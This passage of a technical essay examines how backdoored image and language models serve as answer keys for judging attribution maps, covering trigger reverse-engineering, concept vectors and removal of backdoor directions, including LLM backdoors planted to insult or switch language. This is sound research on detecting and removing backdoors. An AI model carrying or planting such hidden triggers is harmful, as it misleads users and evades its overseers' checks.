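summed over the training pictures. The first two terms are those of ordinary backdoor training, with x' carrying the original trigger. In the third, x'' carries a different pattern, and the model has to give the true label y in spite of it. The weights λ₃ and λ₄ are both 1 in the main experiments.

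The pattern in x'' changes during training. Each round begins with a search for the most effective small pattern that shares at most 5% of the original trigger's area, which means practically no overlap for a nine-pixel trigger. The search restarts if it returns a pattern that is too large, too weak or too close to the original. The model then trains against the accepted pattern. This is a min-max procedure because the search maximises the damage that another pattern can do and the training minimises it.

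On CIFAR-10, the procedure cut the average Chamfer distance between working patterns and the original trigger from 3,979 to 23. Chamfer distance adds up how far each pixel of one pattern is from the nearest pixel of the other. The share of working patterns that overlapped reasonably well with the original (an IOU above 0.3) rose from 42.2% to 100%. On the traffic signs, with a more lenient threshold of 0.18, it rose from 87.2% to 100%. Two other search methods gave similar results, though on CIFAR-10 they found only 12 and 6 working patterns in the new model, so their percentages there are based on very small samples.

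Part of the drop in Chamfer distance may come from the search. Ya and colleagues tuned the searches separately for each model to get the best patterns from each. For Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, they penalized large patterns more than 1,000 times as heavily for the new model as for the ordinary one. A heavier penalty yields smaller patterns, and patterns with fewer pixels have a smaller Chamfer distance.

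The training also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.73% to 78.33% and the attack success rate from 97.39% to 93.68%. Ya and colleagues reply that nobody will deploy these models, which exist only to test attribution methods. That is partly fair, but a tester wants to know how a method will do on the models that people use, and the new model differs from those more than an ordinary backdoored model does.

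The ranking of the methods hardly changed with the new models. LIME came first, occlusion second and feature ablation third on both datasets. With ordinary backdoors and the revised scoring, the order had been the same on CIFAR-10 and nearly the same on the traffic signs. Ten people who graded maps from the traffic-sign model produced the same ranking, but people can judge only whether a map looks right. Backpropagation and guided backpropagation have identical scores in every test under the revised procedure, which is a reason for caution because it is odd for two methods that treat negative gradients differently.

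Ya and colleagues' diagnosis supports the view that the right answer is whatever the model responds to. But their remedy still treats the designer's trigger as the right answer, and changes the model until it responds to that trigger. The remedy works only for triggers with a mask, because the search must be given an area to avoid. They exclude triggers that cover the whole image because, they argue, nobody wants the salient area to be the whole image.

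### Sufficient and necessary sets

Research on formal explanations gives "what the model responds to" an exact meaning. A set S of input positions is sufficient for the output f(x) if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S

A set of positions S is sufficient if keeping their values fixed keeps the output fixed, whatever the other positions hold. The set is minimal if removing any position would make it insufficient. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call such a minimal set, together with its values, a sufficient reason. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that others call it an abductive explanation.

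Darwiche and Hirth's example is a classifier that decides on college applications. It admits anyone who has passed the entrance exam and has at least one of a previous application, a high grade average, or work experience. Greg has passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. The exam and his earlier application are one sufficient reason for admitting him, and the exam and his work experience are another.

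A characteristic is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. For Greg, only the exam is necessary. Changing a single necessary characteristic always changes the decision, but changing two at once may not. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that says yes if X, Y and Z all hold, or if Z holds and X and Y both fail. When all three hold, each is necessary, yet changing X and Y together leaves the answer at yes because the second condition is now met. A tester who removes several cues at once and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the cues played no part in the original decision.

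A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the output when their values change and the rest stay fixed. One of Greg's is the exam alone, and the other is his earlier application together with his work experience. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) connects contrastive sets to minimal sufficient sets through a duality. Each minimal sufficient set is a minimal set that contains at least one member of every contrastive set, and vice versa. Both of Greg's sufficient reasons, for example, contain the exam and one of the other two items. It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set, so the two approaches agree on which features matter. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still uses these definitions.

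The term "necessary reason" has no settled meaning. Darwiche and Hirth use it only when a decision has a single sufficient reason, while *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) uses it for contrastive explanations.

The strict definition is too demanding for neural networks. Ya and colleagues' ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 97.39%, so the white square failed on some pictures. The square's nine pixels are therefore not a sufficient set for any picture, because changing the remaining pixels can change the output. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) use a weaker test in *What made you do this?*. They replace everything outside S with average values from the data and check whether the model's score for the decision stays above a threshold. To find such a set, they mask features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss lowers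 the score least, and then restore the last ones they masked until the score is above the threshold again. They remove that set from the input and repeat the search on the rest. In a beer review that a model rated highly for aroma, they found three separate sets of words, each enough for the rating.

### A constructed example with three syntactic cues

The following model is made up. It gives the planted output when a sentence has at least two of three cues:

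- A: the sentence opens with a word such as "when" or "if".
- B: it contains a comma.
- C: its main verb comes in the second half.

The sentence "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" has all three cues. Its minimal sufficient sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. No cue is in all three sets, so no cue is necessary. A tester who deletes one cue at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, will see no change and may conclude that none of the cues affects the output. She has to remove two cues to switch the output off, so the contrastive sets are the same three pairs.

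The Shapley value, on which the attribution method SHAP rests, divides the output among the features. As Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, write it, the value of feature j among n features is

Φ_j = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S of other features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present (SHAP averages the output over values of the absent features). Here v(S) is 1 if S contains at least two cues and 0 otherwise. Adding A changes the output only if exactly one other cue is present. The two such sets, {B} and {C}, each have weight 1!·1!/3! = 1/6, so the value of A is 1/3. By symmetry, B and C also get 1/3. Equivalently, if the cues are added in random order, the second one changes the output from 0 to 1, and each cue is second a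 third of the time.

A tester would have to choose among several true explanations. "A and B" is a sufficient reason, and so are the other two pairs. It is also true that no single cue is necessary, and the map that gives every cue 1/3 is correct too. Carter and colleagues' procedure would return one pair and stop, because the remaining cue can't produce the output alone. It would therefore leave out the third cue, although that cue plays the same part as the others. Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason handles the case better. It joins all the sufficient reasons with "or" to give "A and B, or A and C, or B and C". This is a condition on the sentence rather than a set of cues, and it is the only one of these answers from which someone could predict what happens when a cue disappears.

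### A constructed example with a colour shift

The second made-up model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. It gives the planted output when more than half of the 50,176 pixels are shifted towards a certain colour, such as orange. The trigger is a filter that shifts every pixel.

Half the image is 25,088 pixels, so any 25,089 pixels form a minimal sufficient set. The number of such sets has more than 15,000 digits. No single pixel is necessary, and restoring any 25,088 pixels, but no fewer, switches the output off. Assuming that average values don't count as shifted, Carter and colleagues' procedure would return one set of 25,089 pixels and leave out the other 25,087 pixels, which are no different.

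All pixels affect the output in the same way, so they have equal Shapley values. These values must add up to the change in output, which is 1. Each pixel therefore gets 1/50,176, or about 0.00002. If the pixels are shifted one at a time in random order, the 25,089th switches the output on, and every pixel is equally likely to be that one.

The correct attribution map is therefore uniform. Because the filter changes every pixel, the map also matches the changed set, and the two views agree about it. But the same map would be correct for a model that responds when more than half of the pixels are too dark, or blurred, or shifted towards blue. The map contains no information about colour, so someone who saw it could not tell which filter to avoid.

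The complete reason again does better, but only when it is stated in words. As a list of pixel sets, it would be far too long for anyone to read. "More than half of the pixels carry the orange shift" is short because it uses a count and the name of a colour change instead of individual pixels.

### The same scores for different rules

In the example with the syntactic cues, each of the three cues would still have a Shapley value of 1/3 if any one were enough to switch the output on, because each is equally likely to be added first. If all three were required, the last cue added would switch the output on, and the values would again be 1/3. These two rules and the one in the example therefore give the same scores, although they behave differently when cues are deleted.

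*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result of this kind. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data or a black picture. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

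Suppose a user wants to find out from the scores whether a model responds to small changes in one feature of x. Let sensitivity be the probability that she recognises a model that does respond, and specificity the probability that she recognises one that doesn't, each for the hardest model of its kind. For any complete and linear method and a moderately rich class of models, the theorem says that

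specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, so she does as well as the bound allows.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness fixes the score as f(x) minus the average output on the baseline. Changing the model's outputs far from x changes that average, and therefore the score, even if the model behaves the same near x. So two models can behave differently near x and have the same score, or behave alike there and have different scores. Gradients don't have this problem, because they depend only on the model's behavior close to x. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient answers the question correctly if the changes to x are small enough.

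Because the worst case may be rare, they also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance on almost every dataset. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image features were single pixels, which are about the hardest features to test.

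None of this proves that a map of a backdoored model is wrong, because the theorem assumes a user who knows only the model's scores, and a tester with a planted trigger knows much more. But a high score for locating a white square in one model does not guarantee a correct map of the next.

The choice of baseline can also settle the answer in advance. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's averaged gradient by the difference between its value and its baseline value. If the tester uses the clean counterpart as the baseline, the changed set is built into the method, and every position outside it gets exactly zero, whatever the model does there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats such choices as part of what each method measures. It also reports an earlier finding that six methods often ranked the features of the same prediction quite differently, with a median rank correlation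 below 0.5.

Günther and colleagues address the complaint about the uniform map differently. They ask how much someone who already knows the model's output for an input can learn from an explanation of it. They compare all the models that could have produced this output with those that would also have produced this explanation. The explanation is informative if the second group is less complex than the first, meaning roughly that its members are less able to fit random labels. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

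The same holds for anchors, which are rules of the form "as long as these features stay the same, so will the output". Darwiche and Hirth regard anchors as approximations to sufficient reasons, so the result affects sufficient sets too. All these explanations become informative if one knows that the model is simple, such as a shallow tree. Gradients also become informative if they are guaranteed to hold in a whole region around the input. The result is about arbitrary models of tabular data, so a tester who has already narrowed the possibilities to a few cues is much better off.

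*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves, however, that scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions that have just one group of correlated features. It scores groups of features instead.

### Finding out what the model responds to

This view seems to require a tester to know how the model works before she can judge an explanation of it, and if she knew that, she would hardly need the explanation. Judging an explanation against the changed set doesn't require this knowledge. Ya and colleagues go further and say that a faithful test on complicated features is impossible, because nobody has the true map and even an expert couldn't draw it.

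A second difficulty is that when a map misses the trigger, its defender can always say that the model must be using something else, and unless somebody checks that claim, no map can fail.

Experiments on the model can establish much of the answer without any attribution method. Three syntactic cues give only eight combinations, so a tester can write sentences for each and run them through the model. If the planted output appears with two or three cues but not with one or none, she has found the rule, at least for sentences like hers. For the colour filter, she can shift a random 40% of the pixels, then 60%, and so on, until the output changes. If different random selections of the same size give the same output, position doesn't matter. She can then use the result to check the defender's claim that the model uses something else. Finding out which cues a model has learned for a style or syntax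 trigger takes experiments of this sort.

Bilodeau and colleagues give this reply some mathematical support. They show that querying the model directly can do what complete and linear scores can't guarantee. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input, and the tester wants to detect a response of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. If she tries n random values of one feature, she never raises a false alarm, and she detects a real response with a probability of at least

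1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Without the limit L, a response could fall entirely within an arbitrarily narrow gap between the values she tries. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, ten queries detect the response about 89% of the time.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels may take about 20,000 queries, so testing all 50,176 pixels this way is impractical. The tester with the colour filter needs far fewer queries because she has guessed that only the number of shifted pixels matters. Someone has to make such a guess before an experiment can test it, and a model may respond to a cue that nobody thought of. Cues in text are also hard to change one at a time. For example, deleting "when" from the start of a sentence removes the cue but also makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the model may respond to that too.

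The answer also does not carry over from one model to the next. The cues in the syntactic example nearly always occur together in the poisoned sentences, so a model could use the comma, the opening word or both. Two training runs on the same data might settle on different cues. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study this problem for ordinary correlated features and argue that no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. They propose averaging over many models and reporting ties.

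Their preprint needs careful reading. For instance, it wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since SHAP has both. But the core of the preprint's own proof is four lines, and it assumes little more than that equally good models can rank the same features in opposite orders. If backdoored models differ in this way, a tester who retrains her model has to repeat the experiments before she can score another map.

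## The view that the right answer is a property and not a place

On a third view, a correct explanation states a property of the whole input, such as "the image has been tinted orange" or "the sentence opens with a subordinate clause", and needn't point to any part of it. Unlike the uniform map for the colour filter, it lets a reader predict what the model will do with new inputs.

"Because it was late, we left" and "We left because it was late" use the same words, but only the first sentence fits the template. A map of the first sentence may give "because" a high score, which shows that the word matters but not that the position of its clause is the reason. A reader who saw maps of both sentences might guess that the order matters. The explanation would then be her guess, with the maps as evidence for it.

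The view also covers patches. "There is a yellow square in the bottom right corner" is a property that includes a place. If the square triggers the backdoor anywhere in the picture, the explanation can leave out the corner, whereas a map of a single picture looks the same whether or not the position matters.

The explanation must state the property specifically. "The image has been tinted" is incomplete if only an orange tint, or only a strong orange tint, triggers the backdoor. The explanation must also name what the model responds to, which may be something else the filter changes, such as darker shadows. Defenders of the view therefore need a way to find out which properties a model uses.

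### Concept activation vectors

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for directions in this space that stand for human concepts, such as stripes. They call such a direction a concept activation vector. To get one for an orange tint, a tester would proceed as follows:

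1. Collect photographs with the tint and a random set of other photographs. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, towards the tinted side. This is the vector v.
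5. Measure how fast the logit of a label rises when the activations move slightly along v.

The last step gives the directional derivative,

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the list of activations for the input x, and h is the part of the model that turns these activations into the label's logit. Suppose that there are only two activations, that the gradient ∇h is (2, −1) and that v is (0.8, 0.6). Then S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a step of 0.1 along v raises the logit by about 0.1. A saliency map based on gradients answers the same kind of question for one pixel at a time, while S gives a single number for the tint.

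Kim and colleagues then compute the TCAV score, the share of a class's inputs for which S is positive. The score doesn't depend on how large S is, so it can be 1 even when the effect is too weak to change any output.

Any two sets of pictures will produce some boundary, so even a meaningless set produces a vector. Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but this test removed it.

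But a vector can pass the test and still stand for something other than the intended concept. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to the vector all showed pinstripes, probably because of the executives' suits. If most of the tinted photographs in the tester's set showed beaches, her vector might partly stand for sand. With a planted filter, she can avoid this by using the same photographs with and without the tint.

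Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a case where they knew the approximate answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each one, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had used the picture rather than the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, whether a network relied on the picture or the caption depended on how reliable the captions had been in training. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

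They showed attribution maps from two of these networks to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is a poor result for the two attribution methods, because the task should have suited them, since a caption has a definite place.

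### Starting from a phrase

Collecting examples is slow, particularly in medicine. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, get the vector from a phrase instead. They use CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in one shared space, so that a photograph of a toad lies near the words "a toad". For a set of pictures, they record both CLIP's representation and the activations of the model they want to explain, and train a linear function h to convert the first into the second. Because CLIP puts texts in the same space as pictures, h can convert a phrase too:

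v = h(CLIP(phrase))

A second function converts in the opposite direction, and the training penalises any change in a picture or phrase that is converted and then converted back. Nicolson and colleagues use the layer just before the output, where the gradient is the same for every input. This lets them rank thousands of phrases by their directional derivatives without running more pictures through the model.

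Their main test used chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis also had a device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports. Of the 50 sentences with the highest derivatives for atelectasis, 44 mentioned devices and 2 concerned atelectasis itself. For a model trained on the full data, 13 mentioned devices and 28 concerned atelectasis. The method therefore detected the planted bias, but one needs a second model for comparison, because some device sentences rank highly even without the bias. TextCAVs also identified four secret object triggers in the contest that Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*.

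The method can only rank the phrases someone gives it, and a phrase such as "Gotham filter" yields a useful vector only if CLIP places Gotham-filtered photographs near it. When an irrelevant sentence ranks high, Nicolson and colleagues can't easily tell whether the model uses it, the function h is inaccurate, or the gradient is noisy.

### A mask in other coordinates

Another way to describe a property is to keep the patch formula but change what the mask covers. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, define a triggered picture as

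x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ converts a picture from pixels into some other description, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. Between the two conversions, the mask m and the pattern t do what M and Δ do in the patch formula. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the result is the patch formula. Wang and colleagues sort triggers by the description in which the change takes place. Patches and blended patterns belong to pixel space, Instagram filters to what they call signal space, slight warping to a feature space, and a reduction in the number of colour levels to a numerical space.

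For example, one can describe a pixel's colour by its hue (a position on the colour wheel, in degrees), saturation (how strong the colour is) and value (how bright it is) instead of its red, green and blue. Suppose a filter shifts every hue by 120 degrees. A pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 has a hue of 20 degrees, a saturation of 0.75 and a value of 200. The filter changes its hue to 140 degrees and leaves its saturation and value the same, but its red, green and blue all change, to 50, 200 and 100.

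Rotating a pixel's hue by 120 degrees moves its red, green and blue values round by one channel, so a value stays the same only if it equals the one that replaces it. In a colourful photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this changes nearly all of the 150,528 RGB values. If the same photograph is described by hue, saturation and value (HSV), at most 50,176 numbers change, all of them in the hue channel. Whether the trigger is spread across the whole image description or confined to one of its three channels therefore depends on the coordinates used.

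Whether a trigger is localised depends on the coordinates used to describe the picture. Tao and colleagues search for triggers in normally trained models using the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. In one of their examples, the change is mostly in the fine, high-frequency waves, but in the photograph it looks like raindrops or ripples. Conversely, changing a single pixel changes the strength or position of practically every wave, so even the smallest possible patch is spread over the whole Fourier description.

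The formula doesn't cover every filter. It can replace a hue with a fixed one or mix the two, but it can't add 120 degrees to whatever hue was there. A filter that sets every hue to orange, at 30 degrees, fits the formula if m is 1 for hue and 0 for everything else, and t is 30. No other choice of φ would make the 120-degree turn fit, because three turns restore the original picture, while repeating a replacement leaves the picture at t and repeating a mixture moves it ever closer to t. The formula can include the turn only if t depends on the picture.

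Describing a trigger in feature space does not guarantee a small mask either. Tao and colleagues measure filters in a feature space by the total size of the change, not by the number of features that change. They find no backdoor among those they review that alters only a few features, and they suggest that such a trigger may be hard to make. A filter may therefore make a modest total change in feature space but still alter many features.

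### The objection that any trigger can be made local

If we can choose the description φ freely, almost any trigger becomes local. For example, if φ had one entry for how Biblical a text is and others for everything else about it, the Bible-style trigger would change only one entry. But this description only names the trigger, and we would have to know the trigger already to choose it, as with Clark and colleagues' lightness channel.

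Like the changed set, these coordinates describe the trigger, not the model. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees makes a blue sky pink, but the arithmetic of hue doesn't show whether a model has learned to respond to pink skies. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched for an unknown φ. A transformation can produce the target label without being related to the backdoor, so they added constraints taken from the model's activations.

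One reply is to use the model's own activations as the coordinates. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) had done this a year earlier in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They put the mask over the activations of an inner layer and look for the condition

m·a = m·t

A picture meets the condition if the activations selected by m have the values in t, whatever the other activations are. They reasoned that a trigger must work on a cat and a lorry alike, so it should set some activations to about the same values regardless of the rest of the picture. They applied this to filters and warping as well as to patches. When they reversed the sign of the selected activations, the attack success rate fell to 0.26% on average, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

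The tester can still choose the layer, the size of the mask, and whether to replace the mask, which selects a few activations, with a direction, which mixes many. But an experiment can now prove her choice wrong. If the model uses a direction to carry the trigger, adding that direction to a clean input should produce the planted output, and removing it from a triggered input should prevent it. Defining a coordinate called "how Biblical it is" doesn't produce either effect.

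### Directions for triggers that cover the whole image

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each square. One additional token gathers information about the whole picture, and the model predicts the label from it. The backdoored models came from a public collection, and their triggers included ordinary patches, a cartoon blended into the entire picture, a slight warping, a reduced number of colour levels, and a faint pattern that a network generates separately for each picture.

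To find the direction, they ran pairs of pictures through the model, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations:

r = average of (a(x') − a(x))

They then added r to the activations of clean pictures and subtracted it from those of triggered ones. In a third experiment, they removed the direction from the model permanently. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix of weights whose output goes into the activations, the new weights are

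W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

This removes the part of every output that lies along r̂ and leaves the rest. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer used to output (5, 0), the part along r̂ has length 3. Subtracting 3r̂ leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to r̂.

Across the 33 models whose backdoor worked at least 90% of the time, adding the direction r to all tokens at one layer gave 93.7% of clean pictures the target label. Subtracting r restored the true label for only 53.8% of triggered pictures. Removing r from the weights lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%.

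| Dataset | Models | Attack success rate, before and after removal | Clean accuracy, before and after removal | Share of test pictures in one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6%, 0.3% | 95.4%, 93.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9%, 15.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0%, 1.3% | 70.7%, 70.4% | 0.5% |

Only the blended cartoon attack on CIFAR-100 survived removal. Every other attack ended below 5%, including warping, which no small set of pixels can capture. So the models seem to represent some whole-image triggers in a single direction.

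Information about the warping reaches the summary token in earlier layers than information about the blended cartoon does. Each piece of the picture contains a different part of the cartoon, so Karayalçin and colleagues infer that the early layers have to detect different features in different tokens. They think the warping can be detected in each token separately, which would explain the earlier layers. If they are right, a fixed pattern over the whole picture is, for the model, more like a very large patch, and the warping is closer to a property that any part of the picture can show.

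### Was the removal specific to the trigger?

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on average, which suggests that removal did little other damage, though one kind of damage can be missed by this measure. The difference between a triggered and a clean picture includes both the trigger and the model's move towards the target label. If r mainly represents the label, removing it will stop the backdoor by preventing the model from ever giving that label. Karayalçin and colleagues raise this possibility themselves for subtraction in late layers.

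Losing the target class completely would lower clean accuracy by at most one point on CIFAR-100 and half a point on Tiny ImageNet, so the observed drops of 0.6 and 0.3 points are compatible with a model that hardly ever gives the target label. On CIFAR-10, losing a class would lower accuracy by nearly ten points, and it fell by 1.5. The evidence for a specific effect is therefore good on CIFAR-10 and weak on the other two datasets. Measuring accuracy on clean pictures of the target class alone would show whether the model still recognizes that class. A tester could also compute r from pictures that already belong to the target class. The model gives them the same label with and without the trigger, so the difference would reflect the trigger more than a change of label.

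The main text reports no run that removed a random direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, removing a random direction would probably have little effect on the backdoor, so this gap matters less than the one about the target class.

Changes other than the trigger can also push activations in a direction similar to r. Karayalçin and colleagues made small adversarial changes to pictures without a trigger. When the backdoor's trigger was warping or reduced colour levels, the changes that led to the target label had this effect in the middle layers. When the trigger was an ordinary patch, the effect was weaker and appeared only in the last layers.

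Even a perfectly specific direction r shows only that the model uses something that the triggered pictures have and the clean ones lack. Warping a picture also softens its fine detail, and r would look the same whether the model had learned to use the warping or the softening. To find out which, the tester has to warp some pictures without softening them, soften others without warping them, and see which set moves along r. She could also make a concept activation vector for each property and compare it with r.

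### Language models

Experiments on language models give a clearer case of a removal that wasn't specific. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted backdoors in models with about four billion parameters, using inserted strings as triggers. One backdoor made the model respond with an insult. They found the backdoor direction by comparing average activations during triggered and ordinary responses. When they removed it from the insult model built on Google's Gemma 3, the attack success rate fell to 5.5%, and scores on tests of general ability fell by an average of only 0.26%. But the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 points.

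The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such requests. When Kim and colleagues protected four refusal directions during the removal, the rise was 5.8 points and the attack success rate was 3%. The tests of general ability had not revealed the problem, so a tester who checks only ordinary accuracy could call a removal specific when it isn't.

The method worked least well on backdoors whose planted response is a refusal. The attack success rate stayed as high as 15.5% in one case. Kim and colleagues explain that the backdoor direction in such cases largely coincides with the refusals they wanted to keep. This supports the suspicion about the image models, because here too the direction contains the planted output as well as the trigger.

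*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders instead of a single averaged direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. The backdoored models continue an English prompt in another language when it contains certain trigger words. Some features in the attention parts of the model, which move information between words, and the MLP parts, which process it at each word, detected the trigger words, but changing these features gave no useful control over the output. In the residual stream, the running total to which all the parts add, switching off selected features suppressed the change of language, and switching on others made the model continue clean prompts in the target language, mainly French.

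If a feature is active on every Biblical sentence and inactive on all others, the model may still be detecting the style without using it. The controlling features do affect the output, but they may not represent the trigger. The trigger activates machinery for switching languages that the model already had, so a feature that makes a clean prompt continue in French may represent French rather than the trigger words.

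None of these language-model experiments uses a writing style, a sentence template or a topic as the trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that semantic triggers may spread over a model's internal representations and be harder to remove than fixed strings. The warping shows that a trigger can be spread over the whole input and still have a single direction inside the model. It is an open question whether the same is true of a topic.

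To test the syntactic template, the experiment would need sentences that differ in little besides the template. Pairs such as "Because it was late, we left" and "We left because it was late" differ only in word order and the comma. A direction computed from these pairs could still stand for the comma, so the tester would add sentences like "After dinner, we left", which have an early comma but no subordinate clause. If removing the direction computed from the pairs stops the backdoor, and removing a direction for early commas doesn't, she has good evidence that the model uses the clause. She would also need to check that the edited model still correctly interprets sentences that open with "because".

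That last check is harder to interpret when the trigger is a fork. A model that recognises forks probably has a direction for them whether or not anyone plants a backdoor. Removing that direction may stop the planted output and also make the model worse at recognising forks. Someone repairing the model would not want this damage, but someone marking the explanation "there is a fork in the picture" would expect it if the explanation is right.

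## Whether location scores still separate good explanations from bad

A location score is useful only if good maps score higher than bad ones. That depends largely on how much of the input the answer key covers.

The following comparison of a patch trigger and a filter trigger is a calculation, not a published result. The patch is 64 by 64 pixels and covers 8.2% of a 224 by 224 picture. A perfect map puts all its attribution on the patch's 4,096 pixels, while a random map scatters it over the whole picture. The filter changes every pixel. For both triggers, the tester uses the changed pixels as her answer key and treats the 8.2% of pixels with the highest attribution as highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the key, recall is the share of the key that is highlighted, and attribution share is the share of total attribution that falls inside the key.

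| Score | Patch, perfect map | Patch, random map | Filter, any map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Attribution share | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| IOU | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

With the filter, the key covers every pixel, so no map can highlight a wrong one. Even a randomly generated map gets a precision and attribution share of 1, and recall at the top k% is always k%. Drawing a box round the highlighted region makes the scoring worse, because IOU then equals the share of the picture inside the box. Two stray pixels in opposite corners get a perfect score, while a map that highlights a tinted sky scores only the share of the picture that the sky takes up.

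If the key covers a share p of the input, a random map has an expected attribution share of p and a perfect map has 1. The gap between them is 1 − p, which is 0.92 for the patch and 0 for the filter. A filter that turns photographs grey leaves already grey pixels unchanged, so p might be 0.98 rather than 1. A map then scores lower only if it highlights areas that were already grey, such as pavement, which has little to do with whether it explains the output.

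### Swapping pixels and words

A tester can score an explanation map without knowing where the trigger is, by replacing the map's highest-scoring pixels with clean ones and checking whether the backdoor still works. Suppose a model responds to the tint of the sky, which takes up 30% of a filtered picture. If the tester restores the top 30% of pixels, a map that highlights the sky will turn the backdoor off. A random map will restore only 30% of the sky and probably leave the backdoor on, so the score still ranks the two maps correctly.

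If the model only counts shifted pixels, as in the constructed colour-shift example, all maps get the same score. The tie is correct for that model because the pixels' position doesn't affect its output. But the tester can't tell from the score whether all the maps are equally good or the model is reacting to something odd in the restored pictures.

Restored pictures, like the speckled Gotham photograph, resemble nothing in the training data. One large highlighted region leaves a seam and scattered pixels leave specks, so two maps may get different scores because the model reacts differently to seams and specks. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoid a similar problem. They don't measure what a model can do with part of a picture by blacking out the rest, because the model may behave unreasonably on such pictures. A tester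 who swaps pixels anyway should at least run a clean model on the same half-filtered pictures. If that model also makes many mistakes, the scores are weak evidence about the backdoor.

The words of a paraphrase don't line up with the words of the original, so a tester can't swap them one for one. The fifth word of "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" is "child", and the fifth word of the original sentence is "in". Swapping them gives "When you see a in suffer, there is no pleasure". The tester could get a sensible sentence by restoring the original clause order, but she would be undoing a template she already knows about, not using the map to choose what to change.

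### Filters on part of a picture

Applying a filter to only part of the picture also keeps location scores usable. Zhou and colleagues did this with blurring, brightness and hue.

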